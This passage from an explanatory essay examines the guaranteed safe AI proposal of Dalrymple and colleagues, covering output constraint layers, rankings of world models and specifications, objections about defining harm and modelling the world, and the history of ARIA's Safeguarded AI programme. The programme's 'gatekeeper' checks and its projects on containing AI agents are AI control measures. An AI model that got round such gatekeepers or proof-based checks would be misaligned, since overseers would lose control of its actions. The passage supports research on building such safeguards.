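A layer can supply this part of the scheme. Once someone has shown that a rule about outputs is enough to keep the risk acceptable, the layer ensures that the system follows the rule, so the verifier does not have to analyse the network. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues allows this because it does not depend on how developers built the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it. But the layer cannot supply the figures 0.02 and 0.1, which have to come from medical evidence, or determine whether one serious reaction in a thousand is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should ideally make that choice through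 collective deliberation.

The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no model, and Level 1 has a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 3 uses models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 uses models proven to agree with the laws of physics. At Level 5, no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world.

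A constraint layer can look like Level 5 or Level 0, depending on the claim. "The system never recommends A and C together" looks like Level 5 because it concerns only the output, so it is true in every possible world. "No patient is harmed by A and C together" also depends on what patients do. The layer has no model of that, so it looks like Level 0 for this claim, and the first claim does not prove the second.

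### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main objections to their proposal, including that nobody can write down what counts as harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. An engineer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

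They reply that a narrower specification is often enough. The specification for a self-driving car can include traffic rules and a requirement to avoid injuring people, and the one for an automated drug-research system can limit how dangerous its molecules may be. Engineers already write such specifications for robots and medical devices. Researchers have also published formal definitions of harm, and a system can use several specifications at once if no single one is adequate.

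This is a good answer for systems with a narrow task. It is weaker for general assistants, because these may need a broad definition of harm. They accept this and suggest that a logical specification could use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. But those networks can make mistakes too, so an error like the misread traffic light would then be in the specification instead of the output.

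Most constraints on labels in this field avoid the difficulty of fully specifying what people want, because they cover only limited properties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* rates specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, where a handwritten rule for a limited property is at Level 3 and a Level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every context.

### Modelling the world

The other objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

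A model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee then accounts for the model's errors, but it can become very weak. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

Second, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This may be so, but humans might be unable to audit that system's model. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. Their solution is to let the model include a range of things a person might do and to require safety for all of them. That seems sound, but a car that must be safe whatever nearby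 pedestrians do may have to drive very slowly.

Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to critics who prefer testing, since testing relies on future inputs resembling past ones. But it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model.

Medicine is a particularly hard case. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not determine. Researchers would have to infer those facts from data.

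The agent could also learn the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future agents should learn world models that can be formally analyzed and correct them as they go. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable error, which the first reply requires. The full combination is still a proposal.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

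The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative guarantees for such uses.

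In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

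ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for guarantees in physical systems, though the first-round projects could finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper for one system offers limited protection if people can use equally powerful systems without one.

The revised plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the new programme director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme now has two parts: an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formal proofs, and applications, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing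 AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These changes mean that the programme's next demonstrations will mostly be in software, where the premises are easier to meet. A program's effects inside a computer are far easier to model than a drug's effects inside a patient. Ammann also cites a precedent, an earlier American defence programme in which software components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The changes do not refute the idea of guaranteed safe AI, since ARIA's stated reasons for them concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement.

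Even in software, a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. Ammann expects that as AI agents find more of the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Part of the toolkit is therefore meant to help people check them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part would compare observations with the world model while a system is running and raise an alarm when they no longer agree.
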